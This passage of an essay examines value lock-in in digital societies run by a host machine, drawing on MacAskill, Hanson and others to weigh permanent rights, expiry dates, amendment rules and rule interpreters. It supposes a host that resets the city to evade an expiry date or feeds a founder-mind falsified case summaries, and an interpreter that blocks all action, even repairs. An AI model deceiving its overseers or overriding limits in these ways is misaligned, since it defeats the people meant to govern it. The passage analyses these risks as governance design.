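Many people would like to fix some rules forever and leave the rest open. MacAskill accepts a version of this in his book *What We Owe the Future*. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which he says that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for open-minded and "morally exploratory" values, but that removing the risk altogether would be even better. Hanson quotes another passage, in which MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", where people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

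He might think so for the reason Karnofsky gives, that an open society has endless chances to become a closed one, whereas a closed society might need only a few years to become permanent. If an open city has a 1% chance of closing permanently in each century, it has a 63% chance of having closed after 100 centuries. To stay open, it needs a rule against closing that no majority can repeal. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to enforce such a rule could itself take over, a danger he says MacAskill doesn't consider. With digital minds, the host already has that power, so a rule against closing the city adds little danger unless enforcing it requires joining separate hosts.

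A ban on torture is the obvious candidate for a permanent rule. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would affect its guarantee of human dignity, but enough Germans could still defy it in practice. A host could make defiance impossible, so a mistake in the wording would last as long as the machines did. This is a strong reason to fix very few rights, because each addition makes a mistake more likely. If each right has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, roughly Yudkowsky's guess about his own drafting, a list of ten has only a 2.8% chance of being entirely correct, compared with 34% for three rights and 70% for one.

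Expiry dates limit the damage from a bad rule. Fehlinger suggested programming the Sysop to stop operating once its residents had reached a certain level of development, and MacAskill notes that countries might want AGI-enforced treaties that don't last forever. The Sysop might never agree that its residents had developed enough, so a fixed date is safer. But a host that could reset the city could keep returning it to an earlier year so that the date never arrived, so someone outside the city has to keep track of the date. The residents must also have another host ready, or their own people trained to run the machines, because they will still need electricity after the rules expire.

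Finnveden and his co-authors suggest an institution that could change only through a few approved means, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Residents could then amend the rules, provided that outsiders kept the host from copying its supporters or restoring its opponents. Even so, a fair vote might change very little in a full city where nobody dies, because the people who wrote the rules would still be voting on them ten thousand years later. MacAskill recalls the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually progresses because older generations die, and he wonders whether the same is true of morality.

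MacAskill also expects people to become able to make their own beliefs permanent, so that a zealot could make himself unable to doubt. If an amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of a million residents, 333,334 such zealots could block it forever. The city could forbid this kind of self-modification, but many residents would see the ban as an attack on their freedom to alter their own minds.

### Whoever interprets the rules

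A fixed rule still needs an interpreter. Suppose the rule is only "nobody may torture anyone". Without changing a word, one interpreter might allow solitary confinement for a century because it causes no physical pain, while another might ban political satire because it distresses its targets. If the residents can dismiss the interpreter, a majority can get round the rule by appointing one who reads it their way, but if they can't, the interpreter governs them in any matter that the rule can be stretched to cover.

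The preserved founder-mind is meant to solve this, since everyone can ask it what the rule means. But somebody has to wake it and describe the case. Ruth's host could tell it that she had asked to be confined, and the founder-mind couldn't check. Giving several copies different summaries wouldn't help if the host wrote them all. Letting the residents write one too would be better, as long as it reached the founder-mind unaltered.

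The city could let the interpreter block actions but never order them, like Yudkowsky's Last Judge. A hostile interpreter could then paralyse the city by refusing everything, including repairs to the cooling system, but it couldn't make Ruth do anything. Requiring several interpreters to agree on a refusal would reduce that risk, though they might then fail to block a real abuse.

A rule that a machine can check, such as "no program may write to another resident's memory without her key", needs almost no interpretation, so the city could safely make it unchangeable for a very long time. But Victor could follow this rule exactly and still beat the people in his world every day.
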